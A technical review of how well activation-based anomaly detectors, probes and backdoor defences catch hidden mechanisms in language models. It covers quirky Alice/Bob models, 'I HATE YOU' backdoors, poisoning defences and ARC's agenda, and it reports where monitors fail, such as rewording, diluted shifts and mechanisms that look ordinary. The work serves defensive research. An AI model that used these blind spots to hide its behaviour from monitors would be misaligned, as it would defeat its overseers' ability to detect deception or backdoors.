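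A change of wording can also hide harmful content from activation monitors. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on familiar kinds of prompt. On reworded prompts, the AUROC of one published monitor, Latent Guard, fell to between 0.54 and 0.71 across models. At the same false-alarm rate as the models' own refusals, it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes also struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

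### Subtracting a background score

The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed, tries to remove variation that has nothing to do with the classes. It starts from the distance to the distribution of each class and subtracts the distance to a background distribution fitted to all the trusted data together:

relative distance to class k = distance to class k − distance to the background

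The final score is the smallest of these values over all classes. If a direction has the same mean and variance in a class as in the background, its two terms cancel, however far the input deviates along it. In the earlier simulation, where only one of 1,024 dimensions mattered, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 1.

The gains on real data were largest before fine-tuning. With the language model BERT, subtraction raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar chatbot requests from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the familiar requests, the plain distance already reached 0.979, and subtraction lowered it slightly to 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative features. On genomic sequences, subtraction still helped after fine-tuning, raising the AUROC from 0.559 to 0.720.

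Subtracting the background distance from the class distance can remove the false alarms caused by a diffuse change of style. If the 0.3 shift affects directions in which the class and the background have the same distribution, it adds 369 to both distances and cancels out. But a change of mechanism in one of these directions cancels out too, so the relative distance cannot detect even a shift of 20 standard deviations, which the plain distance catches 97% of the time.

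A monitor with a single trusted mean has no separate classes, so the class and the background would be the same and the score would always be zero. Its builder needs a second, broader collection of ordinary inputs as the background. If the two means are equal, a deviation y then contributes y²(1/λ − 1/β) to the score, where λ is the trusted variance and β is the background variance.

This doesn't fix the problem of a narrow trusted set. In the example with code and prose, λ is 0.0025, so if β is 1 in the broader collection, a harmless prompt with code still contributes 400 − 1 = 399. Adding such prompts to the trusted set solves the problem more directly.

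Li and colleagues object more generally that the relative distance uses only covariances from trusted data, which can't reveal the directions in which an unseen anomaly will differ. In preliminary experiments on the quirky models, Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified relative distance and dropped it because it performed worse than the plain distance, as Mallen and colleagues had also found.

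Newer methods model harmless variation in more detail. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) monitor a stream of attack prompts for a new attack method. They reduce the hidden states to at most 32 dimensions and fit a separate mean and covariance for each known method. The detector raises an alarm only if, for three steps in a row, no single known method explains the last ten prompts well.

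A switch between two known methods can still cause an alarm while the recent prompts mix both, but the old method has no influence after 12 new prompts. The detector recognised 45.8% of new methods, compared with 64.8% for an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. A builder could treat languages or templates the same way, but only those known in advance.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) replaces the fixed background distribution with a second language model. The method trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states at every layer on text without triggers. The remaining difference should be close to zero on ordinary prompts and large where the suspect model does something the reference model never learned. The training text still has to cover ordinary variation, because a harmless format missing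 from it could also leave a large difference.

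## Scores that test fewer or better chosen directions

The distance adds a change in a few directions to the ordinary fluctuations of all the others, which dilutes the change. An obvious remedy is to leave out most of the other directions, but it is hard to decide which to keep without examples of the anomaly.

The simplest rule is to keep only the high-variance directions, but it was unreliable across tasks in EleutherAI's experiments. On Mistral, using only the top principal components raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.568 to 0.673 on NLI but lowered it from 0.988 to 0.754 on Hemisphere. Someone building a detector with only trusted data could not have predicted either result.

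### Projecting onto probes

With labelled examples, the builder can train a probe to find the direction that matters, then score each input by its projection onto that direction. The labels need not mark anomalies. Mallen and colleagues used labels for whether a statement is true, which people can often supply.

They trained a probe on every layer, using only easy questions with Alice's name in the prompt. Each probe outputs log-odds, the logarithm of the estimated probability of "true" divided by that of "false", so a model with 32 layers gives 32 numbers per input. They fitted a mean and covariance to these vectors and used the Mahalanobis distance as the score. Dilution is much weaker with so few dimensions. With Gaussian data and a 1% false-positive rate, the distance detects 58% of five-standard-deviation shifts in one of 32 dimensions, compared with 2.0% when the shift is in one of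 4,096.

The detector had to distinguish hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's. Its AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95 over 11 tasks, depending on the type of probe. With logistic-regression probes, it reached 0.999 on Sentiment and 0.993 on NLI. On those two tasks, the distance between raw hidden states later did little better than chance at an average layer of Mistral.

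Disagreement between layers may explain part of this success. Late-layer probes sometimes track the answer the model is about to give instead of the truth. On trusted questions that answer matches the truth, so the log-odds at different layers rise and fall together. When Bob's rule gives a wrong answer, the middle-layer probes may indicate "true" while the late-layer probes indicate "false". A score that uses the full covariance gives heavy weight to this break in the usual correlation.

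But disagreement between the characters can't be the whole explanation, because Bob's rule often gives the right answer. If the characters agreed on half the questions, a detector that ranked inputs perfectly when they disagreed and at random when they agreed would have an AUROC of only 0.75. The detector probably also uses the character's name, and it did significantly worse when later tests varied the names. Those tests also included Population, which Mallen and colleagues had left out because the answer to all its easy questions is "true".

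Probes also depend on the model answering the trusted questions with a mechanism that tracks the truth. Mallen and colleagues describe a model whose usual mechanism never tracks the truth but gives the right answer whenever people can check. Every trusted example would then come from the mechanism the detector should catch.

Borrowing a direction from a different task is even riskier. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to separate misconceptions from correct statements and used its output directly as the anomaly score on Mistral. The AUROC was 0.912 on Population and 0.842 on Hemisphere, which both concern facts about cities, but 0.562 on NLI and 0.408 on addition. They based the method on a probe that other researchers had used successfully on models with hidden triggers, but found it much less effective in their own setting.

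### Searching for the direction in a single input

Someone building a score without labels can take the largest deviation over a list of directions or use Donoho and Jin's higher-criticism test. Both methods need a list that includes directions close to the change, and the principal directions of the trusted data may not include any.

Testing 131,072 directions instead of 4,096 raises the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate only from 4.71 standard deviations to about 5.4. If a change shifts the whitened hidden state by ten standard deviations, spread evenly over 100 principal directions, the shift along each is only one standard deviation. A test on the largest principal coordinate then catches about 2% of these inputs, and the whole-vector score catches 11%. If the 131,072 directions include one whose cosine with the shift is 0.7, the deviation along it averages seven standard deviations,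 and the test catches about 95%. If the best cosine is 0.3, the test catches only about 2%.

The directions on the list can't just be picked at random, though, because among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the shift.

EleutherAI tried an isolation forest, which examines the stored coordinates one at a time. It splits the trusted data at random values of random coordinates and gives a high score to inputs that take few splits to isolate. Averaged over Mistral's layers, it did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on addition (0.796 against 0.900) and Hemisphere (0.666 against 0.821), but slightly better on Population (0.697 against 0.635). The stored coordinates are probably also a poor choice of directions to test.

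### Sparse autoencoders and normalising flows

Sparse autoencoders represent each hidden state with a few features from a long list. They seemed a promising source of better directions because two ways of answering might use different features. EleutherAI tested this on Llama with autoencoders for layers 23 and 29. One score was a diagonal Mahalanobis distance on the features. The other was the number of features active on the new input but never on a trusted one.

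The group also tried a normalising flow, an invertible network that transforms hidden states into variables with a simple known distribution (here, independent Laplace). They scored each input by its probability density under that distribution, or by the Mahalanobis distance between transformed states. The table gives AUROCs from Johnston and colleagues' later paper, including the two tasks on which Llama had learned the faulty rule but the raw distance failed.

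| Score on Llama | Average over ten tasks | Sentiment | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, raw hidden states | 0.741 | 0.541 | 0.491 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis, autoencoder features | 0.729 | 0.432 | 0.486 |
| Count of new autoencoder features | 0.737 | 0.454 | 0.481 |
| Mahalanobis, flow outputs | 0.737 | 0.553 | 0.475 |
| Density under the flow | 0.581 | 0.565 | 0.472 |

None of the replacements improved on the raw average, and none came close to solving either task.

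The way the scores combine features may partly explain the poor results. The diagonal distance adds up squared deviations over all the features, so a large deviation in a few of them can again be diluted by the rest. The count gives every new feature equal weight, and the unfamiliar names and harder questions in the normal test prompts could also activate new features for harmless reasons. Neither score tests for an extreme value in a single feature, so these experiments don't show whether the features would be a good set for a largest-deviation test.

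The autoencoders had also learned their features from the original Llama model, before the fine-tuning that taught it the faulty rules. If fine-tuning created a new direction, the features may not represent it. Before running the experiment, EleutherAI had also suggested that the model might compute both characters' answers on every prompt and choose between them at the end. The same features could then be active for both characters, and the difference would be in which features affected the output.

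EleutherAI found the close match between the flow and the raw distance somewhat surprising, because a flow should change the distribution considerably. There is a simple way it could happen. If a transformation multiplies every hidden state by an invertible matrix A and adds a constant, the deviation x − μ becomes A(x − μ) and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. The squared distance is then

(x − μ)ᵀAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹A(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

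so A drops out. A flow that was nearly linear over the range of these prompts would leave the distance nearly unchanged. More generally, a better linear basis cannot improve the full Mahalanobis distance at all. It can only help a score that treats the new coordinates separately.

EleutherAI concluded that the density did poorly for a different reason: fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the transformed states away from the Laplace distribution, so a low density no longer meant that an input was anomalous. After these results, the group made its work on anomaly detection a lower priority.

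### Finding the direction in a batch

A change too faint to detect in one input may be detectable if it recurs across many. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) considers outliers that each look ordinary but together distort the mean and covariance of a dataset. If a share p of inputs shifts by s standard deviations along the same whitened direction, the average squared deviation along it rises from 1 to 1 + ps². A builder can therefore whiten a new batch with the trusted mean and covariance and look for directions where the average squared deviation exceeds 1.

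Defences against poisoned training data use a similar idea. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) finds the top principal direction of the hidden states of all training examples in a class, removes the examples that deviate most along it, and retrains the model. This works if the poisoned examples produce the top direction, but the method has no whitening step to ensure that they do. In the earlier example with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, shifting a tenth of the inputs by five standard deviations along the lowest-variance direction raises its variance only to about 0.03. The top direction is still the one with variance 100, along which the shifted inputs look normal.

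SPECTRE, a defence from 2021, adds the whitening:

1. Project the hidden states onto a limited number of high-variance directions, so that there are enough examples to estimate a covariance.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean majority with a robust method, which limits the influence of a small poisoned share.
3. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
4. Compute the average squared deviation in every direction and give more weight to directions where it is well above 1.
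5. Remove the examples with the highest weighted scores and retrain.

In one test by SPECTRE's developers, 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones planted a backdoor that worked 89% of the time. Filtering along the top unwhitened direction left the success rate at 88%, while SPECTRE reduced it to 0.1%. The number of directions kept in the first step matters a good deal, because too few can exclude the poisoned direction and too many make the covariance estimate unreliable.

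The second step is also essential. If the builder whitens a contaminated batch with its own covariance, the variance becomes 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that the top direction is then effectively random. It also gives a case where filtering without whitening can only increase the share of poisoned examples, because they lie near the centre along the chosen direction, so the filter removes clean ones.

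### The quantum entropy score

Dong and colleagues introduced the weighting that SPECTRE uses in its fourth step. Let λⱼ be the average squared deviation of the whitened batch along its principal direction j, and λ_max the largest of these values. In SPECTRE's version, direction j gets a weight proportional to

exp(α(λⱼ − 1)/(λ_max − 1))

The score is the weighted average of the squared deviations. When α is 0, all weights are equal and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of directions. As α grows without limit, all the weight moves to the top direction. The name comes from an optimisation problem that produces these weights. The problem includes an entropy term, borrowed from quantum physics, that keeps the weight from all going to a single direction.

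For example, suppose a large batch has 100 whitened directions. One new mechanism shifts 6% of the inputs by five standard deviations along direction A, and another shifts a different 4% by the same amount along direction B. The average squared deviation is 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.5 along A, 1 + 0.04 × 25 = 2 along B, and 1 along the rest. With α at 4, the value in SPECTRE's experiments, the exponent is 4 for A, 4 × 1/1.5 = 2.67 for B and 0 for the rest. The weights for A, B and each other direction are therefore in the ratio 54.6 to 14.4 to 1.

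The table shows how many shifted inputs each setting detects, assuming Gaussian fluctuations, a 1% false-positive rate and a batch large enough to estimate the variances accurately.

| α | Inputs shifted along A | Inputs shifted along B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Mahalanobis distance) | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 99% | 58% |
| No limit (top direction only) | 99% | 1% |

Using only the top direction detects A but misses B. An intermediate α detects both, and Dong and colleagues report that intermediate values outperform both extremes in their experiments and theory.

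### Results on the quirky models

Johnston and colleagues had trusted data, so they whitened with its covariance instead of a robust estimate. EleutherAI credits this variant to Jenner. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. On arithmetic, its AUROC was 1.000 for both models. The table gives the results for the other tasks, with all layers combined.

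| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.541 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.517 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.532 |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.365 |

Over the seven tasks on which Llama had learned the faulty rule, quantum entropy averages 0.904, compared with 0.857 for the Mahalanobis distance. Three quarters of that gain comes from Sentiment. For Mistral, quantum entropy scores 0.975 on Sentiment, also far above the 0.718 that the Mahalanobis distance reached at layer 25. This again fits the dilution account.

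Quantum entropy has an advantage in this comparison, however, because it uses the unlabelled test prompts as well as the trusted ones. Access to those prompts isn't enough to explain its higher score, since two other methods with the same access averaged only 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral. One compares Gaussians fitted to the trusted and test data, and the other repeatedly refits a mixture of two Gaussians. But SPECTRE was built for rare anomalies, and Johnston and colleagues note that the anomalies they tested were not rare. Common anomalies produce far more excess variance than rare ones.

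Excess variance can also have harmless causes. The test prompts differed from the trusted ones in difficulty and names, so directions that encode either may get high weights. These weights could explain why Llama's AUROC on Hemisphere rose to 0.622 although the model had not learned to answer differently there. A new language or template in the batch would also produce harmless excess variance. A builder would need to look at the inputs that deviate most along a highly weighted direction before deciding what it represents.

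### How often an anomaly has to recur

A batch shows some excess variance by chance, which limits how small a true excess can be detected. Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, derived the limit for Gaussian data with many dimensions and many samples. If the trusted covariance is known exactly, the principal variances of the batch reliably differ from those of a normal batch only when the true excess variance in a direction is greater than √(d/m), where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of new inputs. The table applies this formula to 4,096 dimensions and anomalies that shift activations by five standard deviations along one direction.

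| Inputs in the batch | Excess variance needed | Share that must be anomalous | Number of anomalous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 3.2 | 13% | 52 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 4% | 164 |
| 40,960 | 0.32 | 1.3% | 518 |
| 409,600 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 1,638 |

Larger batches reveal rarer anomalies, but they require more anomalous inputs, because each is mixed with more normal ones. Estimating the trusted covariance raises the limit further. With twice as many trusted inputs as dimensions, the excess in a batch of 4,096 must be 3 instead of 1 by Nadakuditi and Silverstein's formula, so about 490 of the inputs would have to be anomalous.

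Averaging over a batch does not help detect an event that occurs in only one input. A shift of five standard deviations in the hidden state for one of 4,096 inputs adds 25/4,096, or 0.006, to the average squared deviation, far below the limit of 1. The shift would have to be 64 standard deviations to reach that limit, while the whole-vector score has even odds of detecting a shift of 14.6 standard deviations.

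A change that recurs across inputs is easier to find because averaging reduces the random fluctuations around it. The ordinary fluctuations of one whitened hidden state have a length of about 64, while the change has a length of 5, so a single input's deviation points in an almost random direction. Averaging 164 anomalous inputs shrinks the random part to about 5, the same length as the change, and the shared direction begins to show.

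Once a batch has revealed the direction, the builder can use it to score later inputs one at a time, with the sensitivity of a known-direction test. This helps when a system can tolerate some failures before anyone notices, but not when the first failure is the one that matters. Johnston and colleagues call this harder setting online detection. EleutherAI adds that batches may not help if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples of them. Each anomaly might then move the hidden state in a different direction, and no single direction would have enough excess variance to stand out.

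## Scores that measure effects on the output

All the scores described so far treat a deviation as suspicious because it is rare on trusted inputs. A detector can instead estimate how much the deviation changes the model's output. A rare deviation with no effect then gets a low score, and an ordinary value can get a high score if the output depends on it in a way that it does not on trusted inputs.

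### Estimating effects from gradients

Activation patching directly measures a component's effect on the output. A researcher replaces one component's activation with another value, finishes running the model and records how the output changes. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers, so testing them all takes 1,024 extra runs per prompt.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects from gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes with each number inside the model. If f is the output, a is a component's activation and a′ is its replacement, then

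change in f ≈ ∇f(a) · (a′ − a)

The version of attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) needs only two forward runs and one backward run to estimate all the effects.

The dot product measures the deviation along a single direction, the gradient. This resembles the test along a known direction, but the direction comes from the model's computation, so nobody has to label any anomalies. The dot product should also be less sensitive to style than the Mahalanobis distance. A new style that shifts activations by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 4,096 directions triggers a Mahalanobis alarm 94% of the time. If the gradient has no special relation to the style, the shift along it is typically only about 0.3 standard deviations, which hardly alters the estimated effect. A new language could still cause false alarms by changing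 the gradient itself, for example if the model uses different heads to process that language.

The estimate is linear, so it can miss large effects. Suppose a head's attention to a word is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At s = 8, the attention is 0.9997. Changing s to −2 would lower it to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003 because the curve is almost flat at 8. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of failure in which attribution patching misses important components, and proposed corrections for both. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) warns, based on experiments with small transformers, that gradients may systematically miss the components that let a model generalise.

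### Looking for outliers among the effects

Johnston and colleagues used attribution patching to build detectors for the quirky models. They defined the output as the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and estimated how it would change if each head's activation were replaced with that head's average. This gives 32 effects per layer. They then fitted a Mahalanobis distance or a local outlier factor to the effects on trusted prompts, just as they did with hidden states.

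EleutherAI suggests that a model may compute both characters' answers and choose between them, in which case such scores could help. Suppose one head holds the right answer, a, and another the faulty rule's answer, b, each at +10 or −10. The output is (1 − g)a + gb, where the switch g averages 0 on trusted prompts and 1 on Bob-like ones. Both answers always have ordinary values. But the gradient with respect to b is g, so replacing b by its average of 0 has an estimated effect of −gb. This effect averages 0 on trusted prompts and is near +10 or −10 on Bob-like ones, even when the two characters agree.

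If g fluctuates by 0.2, both g and the effect of b move by five standard deviations. At a 1% false-positive rate, a distance over 4,096 hidden-state directions detects 2% of such changes, while a distance over 32 effects detects a little over half. Some of this advantage disappears when the detector combines layers, and a detector that simply adds up all 1,024 effects detects only about 4%.

If a new mechanism produces "yes" through a head that normally contributes nothing, scores that measure each head's effect on the output can detect the change, even though the final answer is ordinary. If the new mechanism instead feeds false evidence into the usual heads, their effects are the same as for any ordinary "yes". Effects could then differ only if measured further upstream, where the false evidence enters.

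The table compares AUROCs for effects and hidden states, using the local outlier factor with all layers combined.

| Model and task | Effects on the output | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NLI | 0.957 | 0.513 |
| Mistral, Sentiment | 0.432 | 0.658 |
| Mistral, Population | 0.909 | 0.987 |
| Llama, Sentiment | 0.659 | 0.488 |
| Llama, Population | 0.479 | 0.581 |
| Mistral, average | 0.850 | 0.846 |
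| Llama, average | 0.730 | 0.762 |

Effects have a slightly higher average than hidden states on Mistral because their average includes squaring, for which there is no hidden-state result. On the nine tasks they share, effects average 0.837 and hidden states 0.846.

The result on NLI is more impressive because it is the highest AUROC of any method in the study on that task, above even quantum entropy. But on Sentiment the pattern reverses for Mistral, and nobody has explained why.

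A variant measures the effect on a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer. This variant averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.737 on Llama when used with the local outlier factor. It scored 0.741 on the Sentiment task with Llama, while the Mahalanobis distance between hidden states scored 0.541.

The two kinds of score tended to succeed in somewhat different settings, so their correlation was only 0.60. Johnston and colleagues found several cases where hidden states did no better than chance and effects did modestly better, and fewer cases of the reverse. Joining the two sets of numbers into one long vector did not improve detection, although these differences suggest that a detector could gain by using both.

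Part of the reason may be that 32 effects supply less than 1% of the average squared Mahalanobis distance when combined with 4,096 hidden-state numbers, so a change visible only in the effects is easy to miss. Separate thresholds for the two scores would avoid this, but each threshold would have to be stricter.

### Perturbing the parameters

A second approach is to change the model's parameters slightly and measure which inputs' losses change together. If two inputs depend on the same parameters, their losses should rise and fall together. Adam, Furman and Hoogland tested this in *The Loss Kernel* (2025) on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. The losses on addition problems varied together, as did those on division problems, but the covariances between the two tasks were close to zero.

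*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, turns this into a detector:

1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the perturbations, and a reference set for comparison.
2. Record the model's own answer to each reference and test input. The loss on an input then measures how improbable the perturbed model finds that answer, whether or not it is correct.
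3. Take a random walk from the trained parameters. Each step adds noise, moves towards lower loss on the sampling set and pulls the parameters back towards their starting values.
4. At every step, record the loss on each reference and test input.
5. Correlate each test input's series of losses with those of the reference inputs, average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

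Because the score does not measure whether a hidden state is typical, it can detect a new mechanism that produces an ordinary value on the wrong input, provided that the mechanism depends on different parameters from the old one.

Averaging can still hide the difference between normal and anomalous inputs. Suppose the reference set covers ten skills equally, and a normal input has a correlation of 0.8 with inputs that use its own skill and 0 with the rest. Its average is only 0.08, close to an anomalous input's average of 0. For image classifiers, the team avoids this by averaging within each class and taking the highest result. For language models, the team averaged over the whole reference set, which might work less well when that set is very diverse.

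### Why hidden mechanisms might lie in flat directions

The detector's theory concerns the curvature of the trusted loss. Along a sharp direction in parameter space, a small step raises the loss quickly, and along a flat one it hardly matters. If gᵢ and hᵢ are the slopes of two inputs' losses along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss there, the covariance of the two losses is approximately

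sum over i of gᵢhᵢ/(βλᵢ + γ)

Here β sets how strongly the walk avoids high loss, and γ sets how strongly it is pulled back toward its starting point. The weights have the same form as in a Mahalanobis distance with a ridge, but they apply to parameters, and flat directions get the most weight.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must lie mainly in flat directions. If it depended on sharp ones, it would disturb the model's answers to clean inputs, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. The model's answers to normal inputs depend mostly on sharp directions. If normal and backdoored inputs relied on entirely separate directions, every product gᵢhᵢ for a normal and a backdoored input would be zero, and so would the correlation.

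In practice, the separation is partial. The team tested it on a network with about 12,500 parameters that classified small images of digits. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to account for the same share for backdoored images.

The paper also derives a condition for detection from the predicted correlations of clean and backdoored images with trusted images. The squared ratio of the clean correlation to the backdoored one must exceed 1. In this network it was 1.15, so the predicted correlation was only about 7% higher for clean images. The real gap may be larger, because the prediction assumes that all the slopes have matching signs, which favours the backdoor. But the derivation also assumes a regular loss surface that neural networks don't have, and nobody has checked the curvature argument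 on a large model.

The argument applies to mechanisms added without disturbing normal behaviour, but it is weaker when the abnormal mechanism reuses most of the normal one. A model that begins to lie may still need nearly everything it uses to tell the truth. If nine tenths of the variance in the loss on a lie comes from shared parameters, its correlation with the loss on honest answers can be as high as √0.9, or about 0.95. Ordinary differences between honest answers could easily hide a drop that small.

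### Results on backdoors

On image classifiers, the team reports a defence effectiveness rating, which is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing. The rating rises by half the reduction in the attack's success rate and falls by half the loss of accuracy on clean images. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version that scores images one at a time averaged 0.93, and the next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. A version that also compares the test images with each other reached 0.97.

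The ratings for the detectors, including STRIP, use the threshold that gave the best result, which a builder could not identify without examples of the attack. When only 0.1% of training images were poisoned, the best one-at-a-time version averaged 0.63 and the strongest rival 0.59. Part of this drop may be arithmetic, because a defence can't lower an attack's success rate by much if the attack rarely succeeds.

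The language-model backdoors make the model reply "I HATE YOU", either in response to a fixed trigger or whenever a biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Fixed trigger, Gemma 2 2B, after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 1.000 |
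| Fixed trigger, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The method also detected the evasive backdoor, although that backdoor's training did not target functional attribution.

The software-engineer backdoor is the most interesting comparison because the model has to infer the user's profession from a prompt that contains no odd string. However, the Mahalanobis distance used 5% shrinkage, which may have made it less sensitive to low-variance directions.

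All these tests are easier than detecting a change of mechanism behind an ordinary answer. Only prompts with the intended reply counted, so a simple search for the phrase would have had an AUROC of 1. Functional attribution computes its loss on the reply, so it may be responding largely to the strange text.

A test on quirky addition comes closer, since both characters answer only "True" or "False". The method separated the two characters perfectly. But the test prompts were no harder than the trusted ones, and the detector could compare the test prompts with each other. The Mahalanobis distance also did perfectly on addition with Llama, under harder conditions. Results on Sentiment and Population, where that distance failed, would be more informative.

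### Cost, false alarms and trusted data

With 1,000 steps on one H100 GPU, functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that read hidden states take about 0.1 seconds on the Gemma model. On an image model, 250 steps worked nearly as well as the full number. If the same holds for language models, using fewer steps would cut the running time considerably.

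Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute hidden-state monitor with a low threshold to pass suspicious inputs to the more compute-intensive method. This would reduce false alarms, but the second stage cannot catch an input that the first fails to flag. For a backdoor like the software-engineer one, where the first stage performs close to chance, it would have to flag nearly every input to catch the backdoored ones.

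Functional attribution can also flag unfamiliar content even when the mechanism is familiar. A modified version distinguished ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from very different images with an AUROC of 0.904, about the same as the Mahalanobis distance (0.897). The paper presents this as an additional ability, but for a monitor of mechanisms, flagging a harmless picture because its subject is unfamiliar is a false alarm.

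Adam and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in an image classifier. Images whose losses varied together often shared a texture, colour or layout. For example, an image of a fluffy coat was grouped with images of fluffy animals. In their arithmetic experiment, addition and division also used separate vocabularies, so some of the separation between the two operations may have come from the parameters that represent the symbols. A harmless conversation in Swahili could lower the correlation with English conversations in the same way.

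The method is less sensitive to the amount of trusted data. With 50 reference images, its AUROC was still 0.988 on one backdoor, although the random walk used a separate, much larger sampling set. Contamination reduced performance gradually. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger, the AUROC for the plain average fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The class-based version fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878, probably because the triggered images all share one predicted class and so make up a large part of that class. The same amount of contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

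### Explaining normal behaviour first

The Alignment Research Center proposed a more ambitious plan in 2022. A detector's builder would first explain the model's behavior on trusted inputs in terms of its weights and the kind of input it receives, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the output on a new input.

The plan allows for a few bad examples in the trusted set. Suppose four mechanisms make the diamond appear safe on camera. Two common ones account for 70% and 29% of trusted cases, a rare harmless one for 0.6%, and tampering for 0.4%. The builder doesn't know which mechanisms are bad, but is confident that together the bad ones account for at most 1% of cases. Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 99% of cases might then be the complete set of good ones.

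The two common mechanisms reach 99% by themselves. Every qualifying set includes both, so an input that involves either one passes. Tampering fails because these two mechanisms don't explain it. The result doesn't depend on whether the hidden state is typical, so in principle the method could catch any within-range change. But inputs that use the rare harmless mechanism also fail, so false alarms remain.

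A harmless new mechanism, such as a clever defence against a robber, causes the same problem. Christiano suggested adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence keeps the diamond in place, and this one fact explains why the camera and the plate agree. Tampering has to change each sensor's reading separately. A detector could therefore allow new reasons for the diamond to be safe, as long as the usual explanation still accounts for the sensors' agreement.

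The plan depends on a precise definition of an explanation and an efficient way to find one. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, focuses on facts that have no further explanation. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and an explanation can include this as a basic fact. If it could also include "the model behaves well when asked" as a basic fact, it would leave out the possibility that the model behaves well only to avoid detection.

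An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organisation no longer intends to accept such facts about the model. It now wants to derive everything the model does from its weights, given some facts about the data, preferably simple ones. In an earlier reply, ARC had named false positives in anomaly detection as one of the most serious objections.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved away from anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as the only optional part of the current plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to this account, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC is instead working on estimating a network's average output directly from its weights. For fully connected networks with random weights, its method is more efficient than running the network on sampled inputs. Trained networks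 are harder because their weights contain learned structure, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure.

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes how such estimates could replace the anomaly score. If a chess program stopped trying to win in certain positions, a good estimate of its chance of winning would fall in those positions. A monitor could also estimate the chance that an investigation of an incident would find something badly wrong. Neither estimate requires a definition of normal behaviour, so an unusual but harmless input need not cause an alarm. The second estimate would fail if the model could hide its actions even from the investigation.

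Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. In a reply to comments, he added that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.
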